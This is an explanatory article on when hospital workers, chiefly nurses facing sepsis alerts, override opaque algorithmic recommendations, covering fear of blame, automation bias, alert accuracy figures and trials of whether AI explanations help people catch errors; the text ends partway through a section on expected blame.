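# Overriding opaque automated recommendations at work: distrust, fear of blame and the design of override authority

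## What it means to override a machine's recommendation

A worker overrides a machine's recommendation by rejecting it. Software now advises people in many jobs where a mistake can harm someone. For example, a nurse gets an alert that a patient may be seriously ill, or a judge receives a risk score before a bail hearing. Workers can often reject the advice, but they often have to decide without knowing the reasons behind it. Psychologists, lawyers and safety engineers study when people override recommendations, when they should, and who is responsible for the result.

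Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California, described one such decision to *The Wall Street Journal* in June 2023. An alert had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, and she was sure it was wrong. Beebe had 15 years' experience with cancer patients and thought the algorithm had failed to account for the patient's leukaemia, according to PJ Media (2023), which relayed the story. She drew his blood for testing anyway. According to the summary of her account in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after a sepsis flag unless a physician approved a departure from it, and she could face discipline if she departed from it and was wrong. The test came back negative, and the blood draw had carried a risk of infection and added to the patient's costs.

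UC Davis described its rules differently to the newspaper. It said that algorithms are a starting point for clinical assessment and that the hospital recommends steps such as the blood draw but does not require them. It said a nurse who feels strongly that an alert makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It also said nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care."

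In both versions, the nurse goes to a physician, but the versions differ on whether she had to draw the blood and on what would have happened to her if she had declined and the patient had turned out to be septic. Both parties have a stake in the dispute, since Beebe is a union representative at the hospital. Even under the hospital's version, she had some reason to worry, because a nurse at the bedside cannot know how a reviewer would later classify a case of sepsis that she had dismissed. Formal authority is what the rules let an operator do, while practical authority is what the operator can do in time and without expecting punishment. If UC Davis described its rules correctly, Beebe had formal authority to use her judgement but did not believe she had practical authority. A survey by National Nurses United, a nurses' union, suggests that other nurses were in the same position.

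Sepsis is the body's extreme response to an infection. Without fast treatment, it can quickly lead to organ failure and death, according to the US CDC's *About Sepsis* page. Automated sepsis alerts use vital signs and laboratory results, and newer AI systems combine these with clinical notes into a continuously updated risk score, as *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* describes.

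### Predictions, recommendations and automatic actions

An operator is the worker who receives a machine's recommendation and must act on it. A prediction gives only a likelihood, such as a 30 percent chance that a patient has sepsis. A recommendation names an action, such as drawing blood. An automatic action is one the machine carries out itself. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* mentions a pilot project in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions.

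*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that machines take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Predictions are part of analysis, and recommendations are part of selecting an action.

A workplace can turn a prediction into a recommendation without changing the software. Scientific American reports that Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge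 nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding volume. The protocol had turned the software's warning into an order. Hospitals have a reason to write such protocols firmly because US federal agencies judge them on sepsis, as Malcom points out in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

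Hart objected to the fluids, so he could have accepted that the woman had sepsis and still refused to give them. Beebe disputed the prediction itself. A blood test could show whether she was right, but it would not have helped Hart decide about the fluids.

An override is a decision contrary to the machine's recommendation. It can be an omission, such as not drawing blood, and it can take two people, as in Henderson, where the nurse refused and the physician upheld the refusal. Stopping an automatic action is different because the machine has already begun to act when someone objects. The human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists the power to "disregard, override or reverse" an output separately from the power to halt the system with a stop button.

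### Why the operator cannot see the reasons

"When an algorithm says, 'Your patient looks septic,' I can't know why," Beebe told the *Journal*. Engineers call such a system opaque, or a black box. Opacity looks the same to the operator whatever its cause, but the possible remedies depend on the cause.

One source of opacity is complexity. A model trained on many thousands of patient records may weigh so many variables that its developers cannot tell which ones triggered a given alarm. The WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a hospital sepsis model whose developers left out any explanation function for this reason. Doctors still demanded to know why the algorithm had raised the alarm, so the nurses who passed on the alerts began reading the patient's chart first. This let them defend a warning without knowing what had triggered it.

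Secrecy can also make a recommendation opaque. A vendor may guard its formula as a trade secret, or an employer may not mention that a formula exists. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in National Nurses United's magazine, reports that hospitals usually do not announce when they deploy AI, so nurses have to guess whether a scanner or pump uses it. The union is campaigning against such systems, but its complaint is plausible when the AI is added through a routine software update.

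The remaining cause is the most mundane: the reasons exist, they are simple, and nobody put them on the screen. *Blood RNA biomarkers and a point-of-care elastase assay*, a study that recruited patients through a commercial sepsis alert, prints the alert's whole rule. It checks five things:

- a temperature above 38.3°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 95 beats a minute
- at least 22 breaths a minute
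- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre
- blood glucose between 141 and 200 milligrams per decilitre

The alert goes off when a patient meets three of the criteria, or two along with evidence of organ failure. The rule is simple, but a nurse who sees only the words "sepsis alert" knows no more about how it works than about how a complex neural network does.

Leukaemia and its treatment can push the white cell count far up or far down without any infection. *Management of sepsis in neutropenic patients* (2014), a German guideline for patients who have very few of the white cells that fight bacteria, excludes the count as a criterion for sepsis in these patients. A cancer nurse who saw that the count had tipped the alert over its threshold could discount the alert, but not if the screen leaves out the reasons for it. Beebe's hospital used a different vendor's system,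 so this does not explain her alert, but it shows that a doubt like hers can be well founded.

Doubting the alarm was still risky, even though blood cancer can set off a false one. Patients with blood cancers are more prone to infection and sepsis than most, and often lack the fever that would signal it, according to *Prognostic accuracy of SOFA, qSOFA and SIRS criteria in hematological cancer patients*.

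### The four outcomes

An operator can follow or override, and the machine can be right or wrong.

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows** | The patient gets the right care. The record shows an alert and a prompt response. | The patient bears a needless test or a harmful treatment. The record shows that the operator did as the protocol asked. |
| **The operator overrides** | The patient goes without care that was needed. The record shows a warning and the name of the person who rejected it. | The patient escapes the needless test or the harm. The record shows a departure from protocol and no bad event. |

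Overriding a machine that was right is the outcome that leaves a visible record of personal error, because the record includes both the timed warning and the decision to ignore it. Some hospitals create this record deliberately. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes an emergency department where staff must log when the alarm arrived, when the nurse finished assessing the patient and when the nurse notified the physician. This is sensible for a condition in which delay can kill, but it also means that a nurse who wrongly decides an alarm is false has documented her own mistake.

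Beebe's case is an example of an operator following a machine that is wrong. A patient had a blood draw he did not need, and his chart would show only an alert, a test and a negative result, with nothing to investigate. Had the consequences been worse, several parties could have shared responsibility. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, contrasts unassisted clinical reasoning, where an identified clinician is accountable, with algorithmic support, where accountability is spread across developers, the institutions that deploy the system and its users. An operator who overrides the system can no longer share accountability with the others.

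Following a machine's recommendation may not protect a person from blame. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected the doctor to be held at fault for a patient's death even if the doctor had simply trusted the machine. But participants also worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI recommendation, and 3 of 20 clinicians raised the same concern in another interview study, *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*. These are small numbers, and they reflect fears rather than verdicts. They suggest that some clinicians expect a blame penalty, meaning worse personal consequences for an error made against a recommendation than for the same error made without one.

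A correct override leaves almost no evidence that it was correct. Hart's patient never received the fluids, so nobody can show what they would have done to her. An operator who is usually right to override may therefore build up a record of departures from protocol, with little to show that they were justified.

The operator also cannot assume that the machine is usually right or usually wrong. Hwang cites a 2023 evaluation in which one widely used sepsis warning system missed over 67 percent of cases. Scientific American has reported on another system that helped staff treat sepsis nearly two hours earlier on average and cut hospital deaths from it by 18 percent.

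### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and defensive compliance

Suppose a hospital finds from its records that nurses act on almost every sepsis alert, including the false ones. The obvious diagnosis is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists understand it mainly as a problem of attention, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The operator doesn't check because they are tired or overloaded, or because the screen presents the answer too smoothly.

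Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is more accurate than people. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper about people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. Parasuraman and Riley made a similar distinction in 1997, calling over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They observed that false alarms commonly cause disuse.

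Beebe fits neither description, because she had checked and concluded for herself that the alert was wrong. She described what is better called defensive compliance, in which a person follows a recommendation they believe is wrong because doing so is safer for them.

The words "for oneself" matter here. A nurse who puts the chance of sepsis at one in fifty may still draw the blood for the patient's sake, since a missed case can kill and a needless draw usually does little harm. That is ordinary caution, and many people would say Beebe should have drawn the blood for that reason. By her own account, it was not her reason. She spoke of moral distress, which The Oncology Nurse's *Beyond Burnout* (2026) explains as recognising what one believes is the ethical action and feeling constrained from taking it.

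In the hospital's records, Beebe's compliance would look just like trust. Researchers on human-AI decisions treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against substituting observed dependence for trustworthiness. An alert log records only dependence. Beebe's attitude is on record only because a reporter, Hwang, asked her. "Everybody on my unit knows the sepsis warning system is not helpful," she said, but a manager looking at the unit's response times might have concluded that the nurses accepted it.

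Some writers use "automation bias" broadly enough to cover both inattention and fear. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions officials who rubber-stamp a computer's output for lack of time, context or skill, and others who follow it to minimise their own responsibility. Directly afterwards, it introduces the term as the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. This is a reasonable description of the behaviour, but it is too coarse to guide a remedy, because what helps an inattentive operator does little for a frightened one.

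Automation bias calls for measures that restore checking, such as a lighter workload, a better screen or training. A warning not to over-rely on the algorithm would not have helped Beebe, who was already certain it was wrong. She would have chosen differently only if she had expected different consequences for a mistaken override. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and behavior in interviews with students, who trusted their human teachers more than AI but often went to the AI because they would not be judged for asking. It concludes that making the AI more accurate or better explained may not reduce over-reliance if trust was never the cause. Students choosing a study aid are in a very different position from nurses facing discipline, but the same reasoning applies. Algorithm aversion needs a different remedy, and one proposal is to let people adjust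 the algorithm's output slightly.

Misdiagnosing why operators follow a machine's recommendation can do harm as well as waste effort. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can go too far and lead people to discount good advice. They also doubt that a single decision can show that the bias was at work. The same must be true of defensive compliance, since operators have good reason not to admit it to their employer.

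The two can also mix within one workplace. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the *Journal* that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations, which sounds like automation bias. Other clinicians in the same story expected nurses punished for overriding the software to start relying on it more. A nurse who repeatedly draws blood against her own judgement may, after some years, stop considering whether the patient needs it.

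## Judging a recommendation without its reasons, and what explanations add

A nurse who cannot see why an alert went off can still judge how worried to be if she knows how often such alerts are right. In a hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The alert correctly flags 80 percent of those 50 patients (40) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 950 (95). Of the 135 alerts, 40 are correct, so a flagged patient has about a 30 percent chance of having sepsis.

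The nurse needs to know the share of alerts that come from septic patients, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. It is low here because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces many false alerts. People often expect the value to be nearer 80 percent, but that is the share of septic patients who set off the alert.

Now she goes to the bedside and notices a sign that is five times as common in patients without sepsis. Suppose half of the patients without sepsis have it, and a tenth of those with sepsis. Then about 4 of the 40 true alerts will be for patients with the sign, along with 47 or 48 of the 95 false ones, and the chance of sepsis falls to about 8 percent. The quick way to do this is with odds. The alert gives odds of 40 to 95, and the sign divides them by five:

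$$\frac{40}{95} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{8}{95}$$

Odds of 8 to 95 are a chance of 8 in 103, so if she concludes that the alarm is probably false, she will be right about 12 times in 13.

The patient still cannot safely be ignored. The alert and the sign have nearly cancelled out, but an 8 percent chance of sepsis is slightly higher than the 5 percent chance the average patient in this hospital had before any alert. Whether 8 percent justifies a blood draw depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary draw, which the calculation does not measure.

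### When the model has already used the sign

The second step assumes that among the patients who set off the alert, and not just in the hospital as a whole, the sign is five times as common in those without sepsis as in those with it. This assumption holds if the model ignores the sign and everything closely tied to it.

Suppose instead that the sign is a normal temperature, and that the model already lowers the score for it. A patient with a normal temperature will then set off the alert only if her other readings are bad enough to outweigh it. The sign might be equally common in true and false alerts, say in a tenth of each. That makes 4 true alerts and 9 or 10 false ones, so the chance of sepsis is still 30 percent. A nurse who divides the odds by five counts the temperature twice and puts the chance at 8 percent instead of 30.

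If the screen showed a simple rule, she could check whether it included temperature. With an opaque system, she has no way to tell the 8 percent patient from the 30 percent patient. Even with a full list of the model's inputs, she could not be sure whether it had accounted for temperature, because a model can pick up a sign indirectly, through another reading that tends to go with it.

A nurse has better reason to doubt a recommendation when she notices something that never reaches the record. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Scientific American the examples of how patients answer questions and how they walk. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told the magazine that some patients look unwell before anything shows in the laboratory results or on the monitor. Such signs are evidence the system lacks, at least until the nurse types them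 into the notes, which some newer systems also use.

Double counting can also make an alert look like a second opinion when it is based partly on the first. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018 that used antibiotics as one of its predictors. A doctor who suspected sepsis would order antibiotics, the order would raise the score, and a nurse who saw the alert could mistake it for independent confirmation of the doctor's suspicion.

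Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Over the whole stay, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.87. This fell to 0.62 when the researchers kept only the scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also dropped scores from after clinicians had begun to act, for instance by ordering a blood culture. Scores from early in a stay are based on less data, which could account for some of the drop. But Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, told Becker's Hospital Review that the team suspected that the model's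 data encoded the clinicians' own suspicions.

### How accurate real sepsis alerts are

The invented alert is better than the ones nurses have had to work with. According to Malcom, a 2021 validation of Epic's first sepsis model found that it sent alerts on nearly one in five patients, only 12 percent of whom had sepsis. The model also caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024). Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65.

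Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose a threshold for each one that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The table converts their rates into alerts per 1,000 patients and then applies the nurse's sign from the example.

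| | Patients with sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Chance of sepsis after an alert | Chance after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hospital | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 8% |
| University of Michigan | 41 | 25 | 165 | 13% | 3% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 109 | 26% | 7% |
| Emory Healthcare | 35 | 21 | 63 | 25% | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 43 | 20% | 5% |

The new model is a real improvement on the old one, whose alerts at the same threshold of 60 percent meant a 7 to 14 percent chance of sepsis. It also depends much less on what staff already know. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model's AUROC fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

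Differences between hospitals make it harder to learn what the scores mean. Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 to catch 60 percent of its sepsis cases, while Emory had to set it at 37, so a nurse who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what a score of 30 means. Epic also advises against using the score in the first hour of a stay unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a count.

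These figures count each patient once, but nurses see alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the ratio of false to true alerts both ways for 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They used the untuned version of Epic's new model, which ran silently in the background. Counted by patient, there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked the model hour by hour and counted an alert as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24. The second count is harsh, because an alert nine hours before a real case counts as false, but it is probably closer to how staff experience alerts on the ward.

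Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the hour-by-hour AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, which mutes the alert that would have mattered.

### How false alarms breed distrust

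At the per-patient rate Tuttle and colleagues found, about one nurse in five would see ten false alarms in a row by chance, assuming alerts are independent. In the invented hospital, about 3 percent would. A nurse who has seen ten in a row has good reason to stop heeding the alerts, even if the model is working as designed.

Each false alarm also takes time. Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which pulls them away from patients they already know are in danger. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, says it tests and monitors these tools rigorously and that decisions stay with the care teams. Beebe had a similar experience with a sensor patients wore on the chest. Its alerts reported a change in vital signs without identifying which change mattered, and she often checked and found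 nothing wrong. UC Davis dropped the device after a pilot, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

Alerts can be worth checking even when most of them are false. At MetroHealth, four in five alerts were false, yet a patient with an alert was about 11 times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient there.

If the screen showed what had set off each alert, nurses might learn which kinds rarely turn out to matter and keep taking the others seriously. Without reasons, they cannot sort the alerts, so they can only adjust by discounting all of them, including the good ones.

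However, errors do not always lead to distrust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which physicians saw an AI's classifications and how patients fared with and without treatment, and struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. Nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested, and the paper suggests that they probably assumed it had. A nurse who sees a sepsis alert fail several times a week gets much clearer evidence that it is unreliable.

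### Nurses and misleading predictions

The arithmetic so far assumes that a nurse keeps her own judgement separate from the machine's and then combines the two. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that casts doubt on whether people can do this. The three published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*.

They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. A good rater was very concerned about the patients who went on to have an emergency and not very concerned about the rest. There were four displays:

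- the patient's data with no AI
- the data plus an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- the data plus AI annotations that highlighted the relevant readings
- the data plus both the prediction and the annotations

Compared with having no AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change either result. Annotations shown without predictions had similar but weaker effects.

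The annotations matter most here because they were a kind of explanation, pointing participants to the evidence. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when that evidence did not support the prediction. Participants had the information they needed to catch the error on the same screen, but the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away".

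The nurses were also capable of catching the algorithm's mistakes. Nurses without AI easily handled some cases on which the algorithm did badly, but nurses who saw its misleading predictions on those cases mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient. They do not attribute the errors to laziness or a decision to let the machine do the work.

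The result calls for caution because nearly all the participants were students, most of them undergraduates, and they rated records on a screen without seeing a patient. The percentages compare ratings of concern and don't directly measure how many patients would be harmed. Still, the participants had little reason to fear punishment for disagreeing with the software, so the result looks like automation bias rather than defensive compliance.

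### Which explanations expose a wrong recommendation

An explanation can make people follow a machine more, or like it more, without helping them notice when it is wrong. The most informative trials therefore report results separately for cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. The AI diagnosed 10 of the 12 correctly. Everyone saw its diagnosis and a confidence figure. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some saw a written explanation from a large language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without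 AI.

| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The order is the same in both columns. The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they changed how much people followed the AI's advice, but none of them helped people tell good advice from bad.

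Written explanations still did better on average, but only because the AI was right five times out of six. Based on the figures in the table, they would do better than the plain confidence figure if the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time, and worse below that. A sepsis alert is right perhaps one time in five. The break-even point would not carry over exactly from laypeople judging moles to nurses judging sepsis alerts, but adding a persuasive explanation to an alert that is usually wrong would not obviously help.

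**Feature highlights.** Heat maps and annotations are common, but the evidence that they help people catch errors is poor. Besides the two experiments above, *From model failure to system harm* cites an earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks With Explanations* (2022) found that explanations did not help technicians spot more of an AI's mistakes in reading sleep recordings, though the study had only nine technicians and could have detected only a large effect. A highlight shows which parts of the input influenced the model's output, so it will seem reassuring if the model used the right parts but reached the wrong conclusion.

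Confidence figures have a similar weakness, since they come from the model that made the mistake. The misleading percentages that did the harm in the nursing experiment were in effect statements of confidence. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review work in which displaying uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI, but they note that reliable uncertainty figures are still hard to get from language models. They also describe a more promising variant, in which the system explains its top answer when confidence is high and lays out the alternatives when it is low.

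**Error rates for similar cases.** An error rate comes from past results, so it does not depend on the model's own opinion of itself. It is also the number with which the nurse's calculation began. Hospitals that validate their models already have the data. In the Boston figures, an alert on a patient under 34 was right 23 percent of the time, and one on a patient over 69 about 14 percent. The model also missed 65 percent of the sepsis cases in the younger group, so a quiet screen meant less for them. One line of text could convey either fact. The difficulty is in choosing what counts as similar: a leukaemia nurse needs the rate for leukaemia patients, and a single hospital may have too few cases to estimate it. (The same figure may come up again if a case goes to court and jurors hear it.)

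**Statements of missing data.** With a line such as "no blood count yet" or "diagnosis of leukaemia not used", the nurse could tell whether she can safely add what she knows. Such a line is short and directly addresses the double-counting problem. Morey, Rayo and Woods begin their preliminary list of design principles with a similar idea, that a machine should convey how it is misaligned with the world even when it cannot detect the misalignment. In practice, designers have to write down in advance what the model leaves out. Suchi Saria, who runs a machine learning and health care laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that tools should identify the specific signals behind an alert. A nurse who has both lists, of what the model used and what it left out, can do the second step of the calculation properly. The case for the lists here rests on that logic, and a nurse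 could still ignore them, as the students ignored the annotations.

Xu and colleagues also had half the participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the rest saw the AI's from the start. When the AI was wrong, seeing its diagnosis first led to worse results, both for the public and for the 153 primary care physicians in a companion experiment. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* suggests that an interface could require users to commit to a first hypothesis before it shows them any AI output. Some designers go further and withhold certain recommendations.

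Of the five methods, asking for the operator's judgement first has the most direct support from a trial that separated right advice from wrong. A nurse who forms her judgement before seeing the score can't be copying it, so her judgement adds evidence. But alerts are meant to interrupt people, and writing down a judgement first takes time. Epic's model updates its scores every 15 minutes, and a nurse with six patients can't record an opinion on each of them that often. The method suits a radiologist reading scans much better than a nurse on a ward.

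### Uncertain scores in a real admissions office

Laboratory participants have no stake in the outcome, but *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied experts doing their actual jobs. The experiment covered 19,545 applications in the admissions office of a selective American university. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but had learned from slightly different historical data. The two models placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officer would see.

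This makes it possible to measure how much the arbitrary part of a score affects decisions. Applicants whose officers saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the models disagreed widely.

The officers saw a score without any figure for its uncertainty, so the experiment does not test whether displaying uncertainty helps. It does show that experts are not always swayed by a score, even when nobody has told them how uncertain it is. We cannot judge whether they were wise to resist it, because there is no correct answer to who deserves a place. The result would also have been the same if the officers had never looked at the scores.

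Differences in setting may explain the striking contrast with the nursing experiment. Admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, along with a coarse score that triggered no action, while the nursing students had a chart and a red bar about an emergency. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of a child welfare hotline where workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk. Those workers also had their own information from the call. Independent evidence seems to protect people from wrong recommendations better than an explanation of the machine's reasoning does, though the comparison is across very different jobs.

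### Do explanations cure over-reliance?

The skin experiment is evidence against the intuitive claim that explanations help laypeople see the mistakes of a system they would otherwise follow blindly, and the nursing experiment is evidence against the same claim for students. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that neither group had the expertise to judge an explanation.

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' companion experiment give this reply some support. They had to name skin conditions from photographs, with no list of options, and they improved with AI help whether or not the AI was right. But they did not need the explanations to improve. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that accuracy rose by 25.8 percent with the AI's prediction alone and by 17.7 percent with a written explanation, a difference that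 was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence more closely into line with whether they were right, which is useful for someone who must decide when to ask for help. The difficulty of the task may also partly explain why wrong suggestions did not hurt their performance. On their own, the physicians' first answer was correct 11.5 percent of the time, so a wrong suggestion could seldom replace a right answer. The nurses who were misled, by contrast, had cases they would otherwise have found easy.

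The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 real cases. One group worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group with no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that got little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors.

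That is a good result with experts and realistic cases, but much of it can be explained by more accurate advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its step-by-step advice was right in 80 percent of the cases and its bare diagnoses in 75 percent, a difference of one case in 20. Radiologists who copied every answer without reading the reasoning would therefore have gained 5 of the 7.2 points. The other 2.2 points are small next to the margin of error, which ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The advantage over the bare diagnosis also fell just short of significance once the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The list of five diagnoses, which matches how doctors are taught to think, did not significantly beat having no AI at all.

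Other evidence is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, measured as agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. If the machine is usually right, this combined score can rise just because people agree with it more often. The review also found studies in which very reassuring explanations were associated with over-reliance. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) examined four commonly studied influences, including explainability, and found that whether the AI was correct and what the clinician thought of AI beforehand had the most consistent effects.

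Explanations have not reliably overcome people's reluctance to use algorithms either. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals for a bonus that depended on accuracy. Some saw charts showing exactly how a model used the weather and the time of day. The charts did not significantly increase the share who chose to use the model, but letting people adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles did. Only 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions, so some people evidently could improve on the model when they could see its predictions and change them.

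On this evidence, explanations can help experts who have the knowledge and time to check them, but the benefit is modest and hard to separate from the effect of better advice. They are not a general cure for over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe over-reliance as typically unintentional, so the claim that explanations reduce it does not cover defensive compliance, where people knowingly follow a recommendation to avoid blame.

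### Reasons for deciding and reasons for defending

People want explanations both to decide what to do and to defend the decision afterwards. The nurses in WIRED's account of an unexplained sepsis model wanted an explanation to defend the decision, so they read the chart to be able to answer doctors' questions.

An explanation helps with a decision only if it would look different when the recommendation is wrong. Like the nurse's sign, one that is equally common in true and false alerts doesn't change the odds. Many written explanations have this problem, because a language model can produce a plausible case for whatever diagnosis it is given. In one of the skin cases, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation matched the mole's irregular features, including its uneven halves, to the textbook criteria for melanoma. The description was accurate, but some harmless moles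 are also lopsided, so it was no evidence that the diagnosis was right. HospiMedica reports that people often found vague or generic rationales more convincing than specific ones, even though specific ones are more useful for making a decision.

The AI's written explanation is very useful for defending a decision to follow its recommendation. A doctor who follows the AI can paste the explanation into the notes, so the record contains a reasoned case for treatment even if nobody thought the decision through. If the doctor overrides the AI, that case is still in the record and can be used against them. Fluent explanations may therefore make following easier to justify than overriding, even where they don't improve accuracy.

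Some information can help a worker both judge a recommendation and justify overriding it. If Beebe had seen on her screen that the model did not account for leukaemia, she could have used this to judge the alert and then written it in the chart as her reason for declining the blood draw.

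## How expected blame changes the decision

A nurse who estimates an 8 percent chance of sepsis still has to decide whether to start treatment. She may consider both the harm each possible mistake would do to the patient and the trouble it would cause her.

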